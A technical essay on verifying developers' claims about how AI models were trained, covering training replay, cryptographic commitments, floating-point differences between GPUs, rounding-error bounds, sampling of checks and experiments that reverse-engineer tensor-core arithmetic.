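# Hardware differences and the verification of claims about how AI models were trained

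## Training claims and why an honest repeat may not match

Verifying a training claim means having someone other than the developer check what the developer says about how it trained an AI model, including the data, the procedure and the amount of computing power it used. Governments might want such checks to enforce domestic rules or a treaty, and a firm that pays another company to train a model might want them too. The most direct check is to repeat part of the training and compare the results. Even if the developer's claim is true and the repeat uses the same program and data, the numbers can differ slightly, because chips and software differ in how they round numbers and in the order in which they add them.

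At present outsiders mostly take such claims on trust. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Laboratories usually keep that number secret. The same day Anthropic's chief science officer published a curve showing how well the company's models predict text after the first stage of training, and remarked that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Both disclosures may well be accurate, but outsiders have little way to check them.

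### What a developer can claim

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes verification from assessment. Finding out what data a model was trained on is assessment, while confirming or refuting that a given model was trained on a given dataset is verification. Verification checks a specific claim, and different kinds of claims about training need different evidence.

A developer may claim that it trained a model on certain texts, or that it did not train on them (the answers to a benchmark, say, or a copyrighted book). Inspecting a dataset can't settle either claim, because the developer may have trained on a different one. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) grades these summaries section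 by section. Grades for completeness are useful, but they don't show whether a summary is true.

Claims about procedure cover the code, the settings and the sequence of training stages. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, gives the example of the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign a list that includes datasets, code, settings, random seeds, chip type and driver version, and tie it to the exact bytes of the released model. The signature proves who made the claim and which file it concerns, but does not show whether the claim is true.

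Claims about compute matter because regulators use operation counts as thresholds. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers drop from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Claims about origin concern which run produced a particular set of weights. They come up when two parties both say that a model is theirs, and Jia and colleagues devised "proof of learning" in 2021 partly for such disputes. A verifier who holds the weights can check a claim about a benchmark score by running the benchmark, without repeating any training.

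Repeating a stretch of training most directly tests claims about a model's data, training procedure and origin. It helps check claims about compute only indirectly, by letting the verifier measure the compute used in one step and multiply by the number of steps. That estimate can't reveal a second, undeclared run in another building, which is why Shavit's proposal also has chips log occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory.

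### One step of training, and how to repeat it

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of training examples, and the software computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the predictions were. The software then works backwards through the same calculation to obtain the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved. An update rule, the optimizer, uses the gradient to change the weights. Most optimizers also carry running averages from earlier steps, and these make up the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as one function:

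(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer state and d for the batch of data at step i. Any randomness in f must come from a recorded seed. Anyone with these inputs and the seed can, in principle, rerun the step and get the same output.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Shavit notes that it should also include the optimizer state, if the optimizer keeps one, because the next step depends on it. To replay a segment of training, the verifier starts from a checkpoint, feeds in the recorded batches in the recorded order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint on record. Replaying a whole run would take as much compute as the run itself, so the verifier replays only a few segments.

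A developer that knew in advance which segments the verifier would check could prepare honest records for those and invent the rest. It therefore has to commit to the whole record before the verifier chooses, which it can do by publishing hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one bit of the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. Once the developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint, it can keep the file private but can't swap it for another without detection.

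A Merkle tree extends this to thousands of checkpoints. Each leaf is the hash of one checkpoint, and each node above is the hash of the nodes beneath it. The single hash at the top, called the root, commits the developer to every checkpoint below it. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning experiments, publishes one root for each pass through the data and keeps only the segments it later draws for checking, which reduces storage.

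The tree also reduces the computation needed to settle a dispute. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the training, builds a second tree and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the auditor and trainer compare the trees level by level, following the branch where the codes differ, until they find a checkpoint that doesn't match even though the one before it does. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge with very little computing power can then rerun only the training between those two checkpoints.

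This procedure fails if honest repeats differ at all, because a hash cannot show that two sets of weights are nearly the same. If one weight among billions differs in its last bit, the hash is completely different, and the search down the tree ends in a false accusation against an honest trainer. Srivastava and colleagues say the procedure always fails with ordinary differences between chips. The developer can instead hand over the committed checkpoint, so that the verifier can confirm its hash and the two can measure how far apart the recorded and replayed weights are. But someone then has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheating developer can exploit any difference within that limit.

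### How chips store numbers

Training software stores almost all of these quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer spacing. The bit layouts below come from *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), except for MXFP4, which comes from *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

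| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| MXFP4 | 1, 2, 1, with one 8-bit scale shared by 32 values | 6 times the scale | 0.5, at a scale of 1 |

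Over the years, developers have moved to the narrower formats lower in this table because these save memory and time. In practice, the chip multiplies in a narrow format and adds up the products in a wider one, often FP32.

Whenever an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the chip has to round it, so the order of addition can change the sum. Badash and colleagues give an example with three FP16 numbers, a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. Computing (a + b) + c gives 1, but computing a + (b + c) gives 0, because b + c is −65503, which rounds to −65504.

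- (a + b) + c: the first sum is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives 1.
- a + (b + c): the first sum should be −65503, but FP16 numbers of that size lie 32 apart, so the chip rounds it back to −65504. Adding a gives 0.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, even when every step follows the rules of the format. Most of these discrepancies are tiny. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes summing four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the program returned 102 different totals, the largest of them below 10⁻¹⁶. A training run does vastly more addition, and each step starts from the rounded output of the one before, so small differences can build up.

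### Where two honest runs part

Order is the most important source of difference between an original run and its repeat, but there are others:

- Reductions are the steps that combine many numbers into one, usually by adding them, and they turn up in every matrix multiplication and every gradient. A GPU shares a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and a cluster shares it again among chips. Rhyner and colleagues describe how the split points move when engineers change the way they divide up the training examples, the weight matrices or the text sequences. The library that combines partial sums across GPUs picks its method by message size, number of GPUs and network layout.
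- Many chips can compute a × b + c as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. Compilers fuse where they see an opportunity, and they do not all see the same ones. The results can differ in the last digit.
- Numbers extremely close to zero, known as subnormals, are slow to handle. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
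- Exponentials and similar functions have no exact finite recipe, so each maths library approximates them in its own way. The IEEE 754 standard, which fixes the result of every single addition and multiplication, does not oblige chips to agree here. Even on one processor, the fast instructions for whole blocks of numbers can give different bits from the instructions for single ones.
- Random number generators vary by platform. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, report that a processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from one seed. Runs that disagree on their random draws separate at once, with no rounding involved. Conventional data loaders cause similar trouble when the order of the batches depends on how many machines take part.
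- Kernels are the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, and a framework often has several for the same job. Automatic tuners choose among them by the shape of the data, the hardware and measured speed. A timing measurement can therefore change the arithmetic.
- Atomic additions let many cores add into one memory cell as each finishes. The order depends on which core gets there first, so the same machine can give two answers on two occasions.

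Thinking Machines argues that atomic additions, which people tend to blame for every mismatch, don't explain mismatches when running a finished model, because the forward pass of a language model usually contains none. In training, a common implementation of the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, does use them. One widely used alternative avoids them but requires 40 percent more arithmetic.

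Some of these causes are harder to remove than others. Badash and colleagues separate causes in software from causes in hardware. A team that controls its own code can fix the order of addition or write its own random number generator. But it cannot change the design of a tensor core, the unit inside an NVIDIA GPU that multiplies small matrices and adds up the products. NVIDIA also does not fully document how tensor cores round.

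### Four meanings of "reproducible"

Engineers use the word for at least four properties, and an auditor who asks for one may receive another.

Run-to-run determinism means that the same machine with the same software gives bitwise identical results every time. The "deterministic mode" of a training framework typically provides this. Layout invariance means that results stay bitwise identical when engineers change the parallelism layout, which is how the computation is divided among chips or within one. Rhyner and colleagues call it parallelization invariance. Hardware invariance means that results are bitwise identical on different models or makes of chip. Statistical reproducibility means that repeated runs may differ in detail, but measured properties, such as the loss or a benchmark score, agree within a stated range.

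Training can repeat exactly on one arrangement of GPUs and still give different results on another. Rhyner and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base twice on two GPUs and got bit-identical results. When they moved to four GPUs and changed nothing else, the loss and the model's predictions shifted. The move changed 18 times as many predicted tokens (the word fragments such models read and write) in the narrow MXFP4 number format as in BF16.

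Even a layout-invariant program, which adds every sum in the same order however many chips share the work, can produce different bits on another vendor's chip, because vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplication differently. The MXFP4 specification leaves the precision, rounding and order of accumulation to the chipmaker. Two chips from the same vendor can also give different results. When Badash and colleagues multiplied two four-element vectors whose exact product is about 0.002, they got 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

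Hardware invariance does not ensure statistical reproducibility. Donaghy and colleagues built their model, OPEN-1B, so that anyone can replay any step of its pretraining bit for bit on several makes of chip, but this guarantee covers only one run from one seed. If a training recipe worked for one seed in ten, a successful run would replay perfectly on all of those chips, but another team that tried the recipe with a fresh seed would probably fail.

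An honest repeat of a training run can produce different weights, which is a problem for auditors. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and deterministic settings switched on, and the weights still diverged. Models trained this way can have similar overall accuracy but give quite different predictions on individual inputs, so they would pass a statistical test but fail every comparison of hashes. An outside auditor will often face this problem, with fewer chips than the trainer had and perhaps a different type of chip.

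## What the theory of rounding says about replay

An auditor who replays a training step on a different chip needs to know how far apart two honest answers can be. For a single sum there is a standard bound. Suppose a chip adds n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one after another. Each addition gives the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is a rounding error no larger than u, the unit roundoff, which is half the gap between 1 and the next number up. The first numbers in the queue go through n − 1 additions and can pick up an error at each. To first order, the computed total ŝ and the exact total s therefore satisfy

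|ŝ − s| ≤ (n − 1) u (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

In FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For n = 4,096, a realistic length for one sum inside a language model, the bound is about 0.00024 of the sum of absolute values. BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, which is 32 times that fraction.

The bound depends on the order of addition. Blanchard, Higham and Mary (2020), in *A Class of Fast and Accurate Summation Algorithms*, give formulas for three common orders, which work out as follows for 4,096 terms in FP32:

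| Order of addition | Bound as a multiple of u | Bound as a share of the sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4,095 | 0.00024 |
| In blocks of 128, then the block totals | 158 | 0.0000094 |
| In pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on | 12 | 0.00000072 |

Adding numbers in a more accurate order does not make a replay match. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even very accurate algorithms can return different results on different runs. *DTX* (2026), which describes a design for a training chip that adds in trees, recommends checking such a chip against a more precise reference, with a tolerance that grows with the logarithm of the number of terms added, not the number itself.

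Cancellation makes the possible error larger relative to the total, because the bound is proportional to the sum of the absolute values. In the earlier FP16 example, 65504 − 65504 + 1, the absolute values add up to 131,009 while the true total is 1. The bound allows an error of 128, although an error of 1 is already as large as the answer.

The total error is usually far smaller, because some rounding errors push the sum up and others push it down. If the errors behave like random numbers, the bound grows with the square root of n. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for checking neural-network outputs within a tolerance, uses a bound of roughly 4u√n, which holds with more than 99.9 percent confidence and gives 0.000015 for the sum above. In its tests on transformers, the differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than its theoretical bounds.

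### Why rounding to a coarser format does not remove the difference

FP32 errors are so small next to the gaps between BF16 or FP16 numbers that computing in FP32 and then rounding to the coarser format usually removes the difference between two results. The exception is when the two results fall on either side of the midpoint between neighbouring coarse numbers. They then round in opposite directions, however close together they are.

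Srivastava and colleagues give an example in which they add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in FP32 and then round the total to FP16. The nearest FP16 numbers to the total are 23.375 and 23.390625, and the rounding boundary between them is 23.3828125.

- Adding the numbers in the order given produces 23.3828144. That is just above the boundary, so it rounds up to 23.390625.
- Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first produces 23.3828125, exactly on the boundary. The rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 23.375.

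The two FP32 totals were 0.0000019 apart. After rounding they are 0.0156 apart, 8,192 times as far.

Two nearly equal values rarely round to different numbers, but there are many chances for this to happen during training. If the values differ by d and the numbers in the coarser format are g apart, the probability that a rounding boundary falls between the values is about d/g. When values that differ by one FP32 bit are rounded to BF16, that probability is 1 in 65,536. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries, so if every entry differed by one FP32 bit, about 256 would still differ after rounding. Rounding makes the differences rarer and larger, but leaves their average size across all entries unchanged.

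Srivastava and colleagues also tried this in actual training, computing in FP64 and rounding to FP32 after each layer. Only 20 to 25 values per step needed correcting, but without those corrections the models on different GPUs diverged.

### How a one-bit difference grows

A changed bit in one weight alters the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and therefore the loss, which shifts the gradient of nearly every other weight. After a few updates, most of the weights may differ. If the replay runs on a different chip, every step also adds new rounding differences.

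Rounding errors grow modestly within one training step. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) analysed a newly initialised transformer with L layers in their paper on *TTrace*, a tool for finding bugs in distributed training. Under their assumptions, the expected relative error in the final activations is of the order of L × ε, where ε is the relative rounding error of the number format. The expected relative error in the gradient at layer l is at most of the order of C^(L+1−l) × ε, where C is an upper bound on how much each layer magnifies an error during backpropagation. C is close to 1, but small differences in it compound. Over 100 layers, C = 1.02 allows an error to grow about sevenfold, and C = 1.1 almost 14,000-fold. In models with up to 128 layers, they measured errors that stayed around the size of ε.

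The effect of rounding over many steps is much less clear. Suppose two copies of a run have slightly different weights, and both use plain gradient descent with learning rate η. One step multiplies the difference along a direction in which the loss has curvature h by (1 − ηh). The difference shrinks if h is between 0 and 2/η, and grows if h is negative or greater than 2/η.

If the difference between two runs grows on average by a factor of e^λ per step, a starting difference d becomes d × e^(λt) after t steps and reaches size 1 after ln(1/d)/λ steps. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. With λ = 0.01, a difference the size of one FP32 rounding error takes about 1,700 steps to reach size 1, and one the size of a BF16 rounding error takes about 550. So if growth is exponential, FP32's sixteen extra bits of precision only triple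 the time the difference takes to reach size 1.

It is doubtful that real training follows this formula for long:

- *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) sets out a theorem that ties the sign of λ to whether training stays near a given minimum of the loss, but describes the exponent as hard to use anywhere else.
- Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that the data and the learning rate keep changing during training, so the rule that governs growth changes too.
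- Exponential growth has to stop eventually. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) therefore estimates λ only up to a saturation time, when the distance between the runs is as large as the region in which they move.
- Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the prediction on a small image classifier. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to separate two runs, but the distance between them did not grow exponentially. The same disturbance did much less harm when it came even 0.5 percent of the way through training.

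None of this work yields a formula for how far apart two honest runs should be after a given number of steps. A worst-case bound does exist, but it is useless over a whole run. Suppose each step adds a new error of at most r and multiplies the existing one by at most G. After T steps the difference is at most

r × (G^T − 1) / (G − 1)

With r = 0.00000006 and G = 1.01, this gives 0.00001 after 100 steps, which might work as a tolerance. After 10,000 steps it gives about 10³⁸, and a verifier who accepted differences that large would accept any model. Yao and colleagues don't chain their bounds even through the layers of a single forward pass, because they consider it impractical for deep models. Replaying only short segments avoids much of the problem, because differences have little time to grow.

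### Ways to restore equality

The alternative to a tolerance is to make the replay match exactly. One approach is to fix the order of every addition, but that fails when the chips round intermediate results differently. In tests reviewed in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 added up products with 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively.

As a simplified example, suppose two chips add 1, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴ in the same order. Each chip lines up all the terms under the largest one and cuts off whatever lies beyond its last bit. If the first chip keeps 24 bits, its last bit is worth 2⁻²³, so it loses both small terms and returns 1. If the second keeps 25 bits, it retains both small terms and returns 1 + 2⁻²³, the next FP32 number up.

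Exact addition avoids the problem because, without rounding along the way, the order and width of the intermediate steps don't affect the result. The most direct method is the long accumulator, a row of binary digits wide enough to hold any possible sum. For products of two FP32 numbers, that takes 554 digits plus room for carries. Adding into it is integer addition, which gives the same total in any order, and the program rounds once at the end. A small software package, phanerozoic's *det-train*, does this for training and gets the same bits on one GPU as on four. It is slower because it bypasses the tensor cores, so its documentation recommends it for jobs such as debugging and audits, where identical results matter more than speed.

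*Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation* (Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, 2020) describes a way to sum numbers reproducibly with much less memory. The algorithm divides the range of exponents into fixed bins and cuts each number into slices, one for each bin it overlaps. Slices in the same bin have their digits in the same columns, so the computer can add a great many of them without rounding. It keeps only the few highest nonempty bins. The bins don't depend on the order of the numbers, so the result doesn't either, although it isn't perfectly exact.

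The accumulator takes up the space of six floating-point numbers, and summing n numbers takes about 9n floating-point operations plus 3n bitwise operations, compared with n − 1 additions for an ordinary sum. The guarantee covers only summation. Ahrens and colleagues exclude differences between compilers and maths libraries, so an exponential that comes out differently on two chips would still make a replay differ from the original run. Their method also relies on standard IEEE arithmetic, which tensor cores don't always follow.

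In very narrow formats, exact addition can take almost no extra computation. MXFP4 values, before scaling, are multiples of 0.5 no larger than 6, so every product is a multiple of 0.25 no larger than 36. If all the blocks share one scale, a sum of 4,096 products is at most 589,824 units of 0.25, well within the 16.8 million that 24 bits can hold. Scales that vary between blocks use up this margin, so CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, checks during training that the sums still fit.

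A verifier can also emulate the developer's chip in software, copying its accumulator width, its rounding and the number of products it adds at once. Researchers have to infer these details from tests, and the resulting software model can be wrong on a few inputs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), which covers eleven GPUs, found that an earlier model of the V100 gave different results from the chip for certain inputs. A replay would also need the order in which the developer's kernels added numbers, which even a perfect model of the chip does not provide.

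The remaining option is to record the rounding choices. In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. The method requires a known limit on how much results from the trainer's and auditor's chips can differ before rounding.

### How many steps to check

Even with exact replay, a verifier will normally check only a sample. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, used random sampling in this way to test whether a storage company still had a client's files. If a fraction f of the training steps is false and the verifier checks k steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

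1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fraction f of the steps in a run would fail a check, a verifier needs about 3/f randomly chosen checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, almost regardless of the run's length. For f = 1 percent, that is 300 checks. In a run of 85,000 steps, 300 checks repeat only 0.35 percent of the work, provided the developer has saved a checkpoint before each step the verifier picks.

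If one of 85,000 training steps is false, checking 100 at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. Yet a developer needs only one false step to swap in weights from an undeclared run, and can train honestly from there. A verifier with access to the checkpoints could look for a suspicious jump between neighbouring ones. The developer could respond by spreading the change over many steps, but that would increase the fraction of false steps and make random checks more effective.

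Saving fewer checkpoints means each check takes more computation. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint every 100 steps, which would divide a run of 85,000 steps into 850 segments. Checking 100 segments in full gives a 12 percent chance of catching a single false step, but it requires repeating 12 percent of the run.

All these figures assume that honest steps never fail a check. If rounding differences made 1 percent of honest steps fail, the same formula gives about a 95 percent chance of at least one false accusation in 300 checks. A looser tolerance would reduce false alarms but would also let some false steps pass. If the verifier detected only half of the false steps it checked, it would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

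## Tests of what different chips compute

Before a verifier can emulate another chip in software, researchers have to work out the chip's undocumented arithmetic by experiment. They give it inputs for which different designs would give different results, and check which result it returns. The approach dates from the 1980s, when a program named *Paranoia* tested whether computers followed the IEEE 754 standard. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* applied the same approach to the V100, T4 and A100, and reported that adders like the ones in these chips can return a smaller total when one input is increased.

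### Hawkeye, test by test

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye to reproduce an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU. Their tests call a single tensor-core instruction, which multiplies two 16 by 16 matrices and adds the result to a third matrix of running totals. Each output is therefore one running total plus 16 products. They set most of the inputs to zero so that they could learn one detail of the chip's arithmetic from a single output. The results below are for FP16 inputs on Ampere, the GPU generation that includes the A100, unless another chip is named.

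The first test was whether the chip keeps every digit of a product. The chip returned 2047 × 2047 as exactly 4,190,209, although the largest finite number FP16 can represent is 65,504.

To find the order of summation, Badash and colleagues gave some of the 17 terms values of about a million that cancelled out, and gave the rest values of about a millionth. If the chip adds the large terms together first, they cancel before any small ones are added, and the answer is the same as if the large terms had been zero. Otherwise, some of the small values are lost when they are added to the large ones. The researchers tried every possible group of large terms, and only the one made up of the running total and the first eight products passed. So an Ampere chip adds those nine terms first, then adds the result to the other eight products. Hopper, the generation of the H100, adds all 17 terms at once.

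The test for internal precision has the chip add three products: 1, −1 and a small power of two. The first two cancel, so the correct sum is the small number, which the chip returns only if it keeps enough bits during the addition. The smallest number returned was 2⁻²⁴, though Hopper keeps one more bit.

The same arrangement showed how the chip handles a number that falls partly beyond the last bit. The chip returned 0 for 0.75 × 2⁻²⁴, where rounding to the nearest value would give 2⁻²⁴. It also returned 0 for −2⁻²⁵, which rules out rounding downward. The chip therefore cuts off the extra bits. It also does this when it converts the finished sum to FP32. Adding 3 to 2.25 × 2²⁴ left that number unchanged, although FP32 numbers of that size are 4 apart and the one nearest the exact sum was 4 higher.

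Normalization means rewriting a result so that it has one binary digit before the point, as when 2.25 becomes 1.125 × 2. Normalizing this value before the addition would move the chip's window of bits up by one place. Badash and colleagues added 1.5 × 1.5, its negative and 2⁻²⁴, and the small term survived, so the chip adds the raw products and normalizes only at the end. As a result, two products with the same value can lead to different sums, as Khattak and Mikaitis describe for the V100 in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*. If 2.25 comes from 1.5 × 1.5, adding 2⁻²³ to it twice gives 2.25 + 2⁻²². If it comes from 1 × 2.25, the chip loses both small terms and returns 2.25.

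The last test concerns subnormals, which are very small numbers. When the chip multiplies a subnormal by a large number, it does not normalize the product. It therefore aligns the other terms as if the product were larger than it is, and loses small terms sooner.

Badash and colleagues put these rules into a simulator, which matched the GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices. It also reproduced products of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices bit for bit. Each of these larger products took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the number format and the simulated GPU.

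The dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which came out as 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100, doesn't fit these rules. Badash and colleagues also found that the L40S's generation adds in the same way as Ampere, the A100's generation, and Khattak and Mikaitis found the two chips identical for FP16. Under the published rules, both should return 0, because the last bit they keep next to 65504 is worth 0.00195 and each 0.001 is smaller than that. An H100, which keeps an extra bit, should return 0.00195. The A100 result may have come from software that added the terms in a different order, since cancelling the two large terms first leaves the small ones intact. The example shows that two GPUs can return different results, but it is weak evidence that their tensor cores differ.

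### How the designs differ

To model NVIDIA GPUs from the V100 to the B200, Khattak and Mikaitis start with targeted tests like Hawkeye's, write a software model, and compare it with the chip on about ten million random inputs. When the results differ, they look for the missing rule, add it and start again. They can't test every input, because even 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations. They learned of one rule, about extremely small products, only because a user of their software reported a mismatch on GitHub.

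*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers NVIDIA's tensor cores and the equivalent units in AMD's MI200 and MI300 series, which AMD calls matrix cores. Its nine algorithms, written in about 2,800 lines of Python, reproduce all of these units' matrix instructions. To find the order of addition, Xie and colleagues put a huge number and its negative in two positions and the same tiny number in all the others. The output shows how many tiny numbers joined the sum after the huge ones cancelled. Repeating the test with the pair in different positions reveals the whole order. They then compared the algorithms with the chips on more than a million random inputs for each instruction. The only mismatches were in the spare bits of some "not a number" results, and no known software uses those bits.

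AMD has changed how its matrix cores do arithmetic with each generation. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, the MI100 adds small groups of products exactly and rounds once. The MI200 series adds in pairs, rounds after every addition and replaces subnormals with zero. The MI300 series cuts off low bits much as NVIDIA's chips do, but it rounds down when it aligns the running total, so positive and negative sums can be rounded differently.

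Three small sums can distinguish six of these designs. The last three columns of this table show how far above 1 each answer lies under the published rules, given FP16 inputs, FP32 output and a running total of zero. The unit is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next larger FP32 number.

| Chip | How it adds products | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ (exact answer: 1 step) | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻²⁵ (exact answer: 1 step) | 1 + 2⁻²³ + 2⁻²⁴ (exact answer: 1.5 steps) |
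|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 at once, keeps 23 bits after the point, cuts off the rest | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 at once, keeps 24 bits, cuts off the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 at once, keeps 25 bits, cuts off the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 at once, exactly, then rounds to nearest | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AMD MI250 | In pairs, rounding to nearest each time | 0 | 0 | 2 |
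| AMD MI300X | 8 at once, keeps 24 bits, then rounds to nearest | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Published descriptions of these chips sometimes contain mistakes. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* contradicts an earlier report that the MI100 keeps only three extra bits. It also finds that one step on the MI300 keeps 32 bits, not the 31 given in the paper by Xie and colleagues, whose released code has the right number. A verifier is better off with tested code than with a written description.

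Knowing the chip isn't always enough either. An H100 can multiply FP8 numbers with a dedicated instruction that keeps 13 bits after the point, or convert them to FP16 and use the more precise FP16 circuits. PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought* describes a test that sets the last bits of each partial result to zero and checks whether the final product changes. On an H100, zeroing the last 10 of the 23 bits had no effect, because the chip had never computed them. Changing one tuning setting made the compiler switch to the FP16 circuits without notice, and the result was more precise.

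### The order of addition in software

A tensor core adds at most a few dozen products at a time, while a sum in a language model may have thousands. Software determines how to combine the partial sums. On NVIDIA GPUs, this software is usually cuBLAS, a closed-source library that selects a kernel according to the shape of the matrices. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, worked out what cuBLAS does in each case.

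Their method resembles the chip tests on a larger scale. In one example they took a sum of 576 terms, put the tiny number 2⁻¹⁵ in the first position, and moved the adjacent pair 1024 and −1024 along the rest. The output was 0 until the pair reached position 192, because the tiny number was rounded away when 1024 was added to it. From position 192, the pair was in a different part of the sum and cancelled before it was added to the tiny number, so the output was 2⁻¹⁵. The output returned to 0 at position 383, where the pair was split between two parts. So cuBLAS had divided the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

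NVIDIA's cuBLAS library uses a finite number of methods to multiply matrices of any shape. Yang and colleagues queried its selection function 8.25 million times to list the methods it uses for multiplying a matrix by a vector. They then rebuilt cuBLAS's matrix multiplication in Triton, an open language for GPU kernels. Their version's results matched those of cuBLAS bit for bit on NVIDIA's H100, GB200 and GB300 for every shape they tested, except those affected by a bug they had found in cuBLAS. For large matrices, it ran at 56 to 93 percent of cuBLAS's speed. An auditor could therefore repeat these multiplications somewhat more slowly with code that anyone can inspect.

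The tests also showed that the size of the block of output that a group of threads handles affects speed but not the order of addition within any one sum, so a training record can leave it out. The record must include the number of products per instruction and the places where the software divides a long sum.

They also changed the Triton compiler to prevent the differences, so that it can add numbers in a fixed, balanced tree, whatever layout it chooses for speed. With the order fixed, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10 percent of their unconstrained speed. They also wrote a program that reads two compiled NVIDIA kernels and determines, without running them, whether they are guaranteed to give identical bits, and a second program that does the same for AMD code. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions on the GB300 and 4,500 on an AMD chip, every match the checkers had certified held on the hardware.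 The checkers sometimes classify kernels as different when they do agree, but that is the safer kind of error for an auditor who wants to substitute one kernel for another before a replay.

### Predicting a whole forward pass

Matrix multiplication is most of the work in a language model, but a replay has to get the other operations right too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that imitates the complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers, on an ordinary processor.

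For the tensor cores, Cankaya used the hardware models of Khattak and Mikaitis and of Xie and colleagues. For the A100, the program places each product in a 26-bit window, with two bits before the binary point, 23 after it and one extra. It then drops any bits outside the window, adds the products as integers and converts the sum to FP32. The largest term, which may be the running total, sets the window's position, so the program has to process the blocks of products in the same order as the GPU.

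NVIDIA GPUs have a separate unit for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, which works partly from built-in tables. Its results differ from the correctly rounded ones by up to two units in the last place (the gap between neighbouring numbers). Cankaya stored the GPU's result for every possible 32-bit input instead of trying to derive the tables. The stored results take up 4 gigabytes for the exponential alone, but the program can then run without a GPU.

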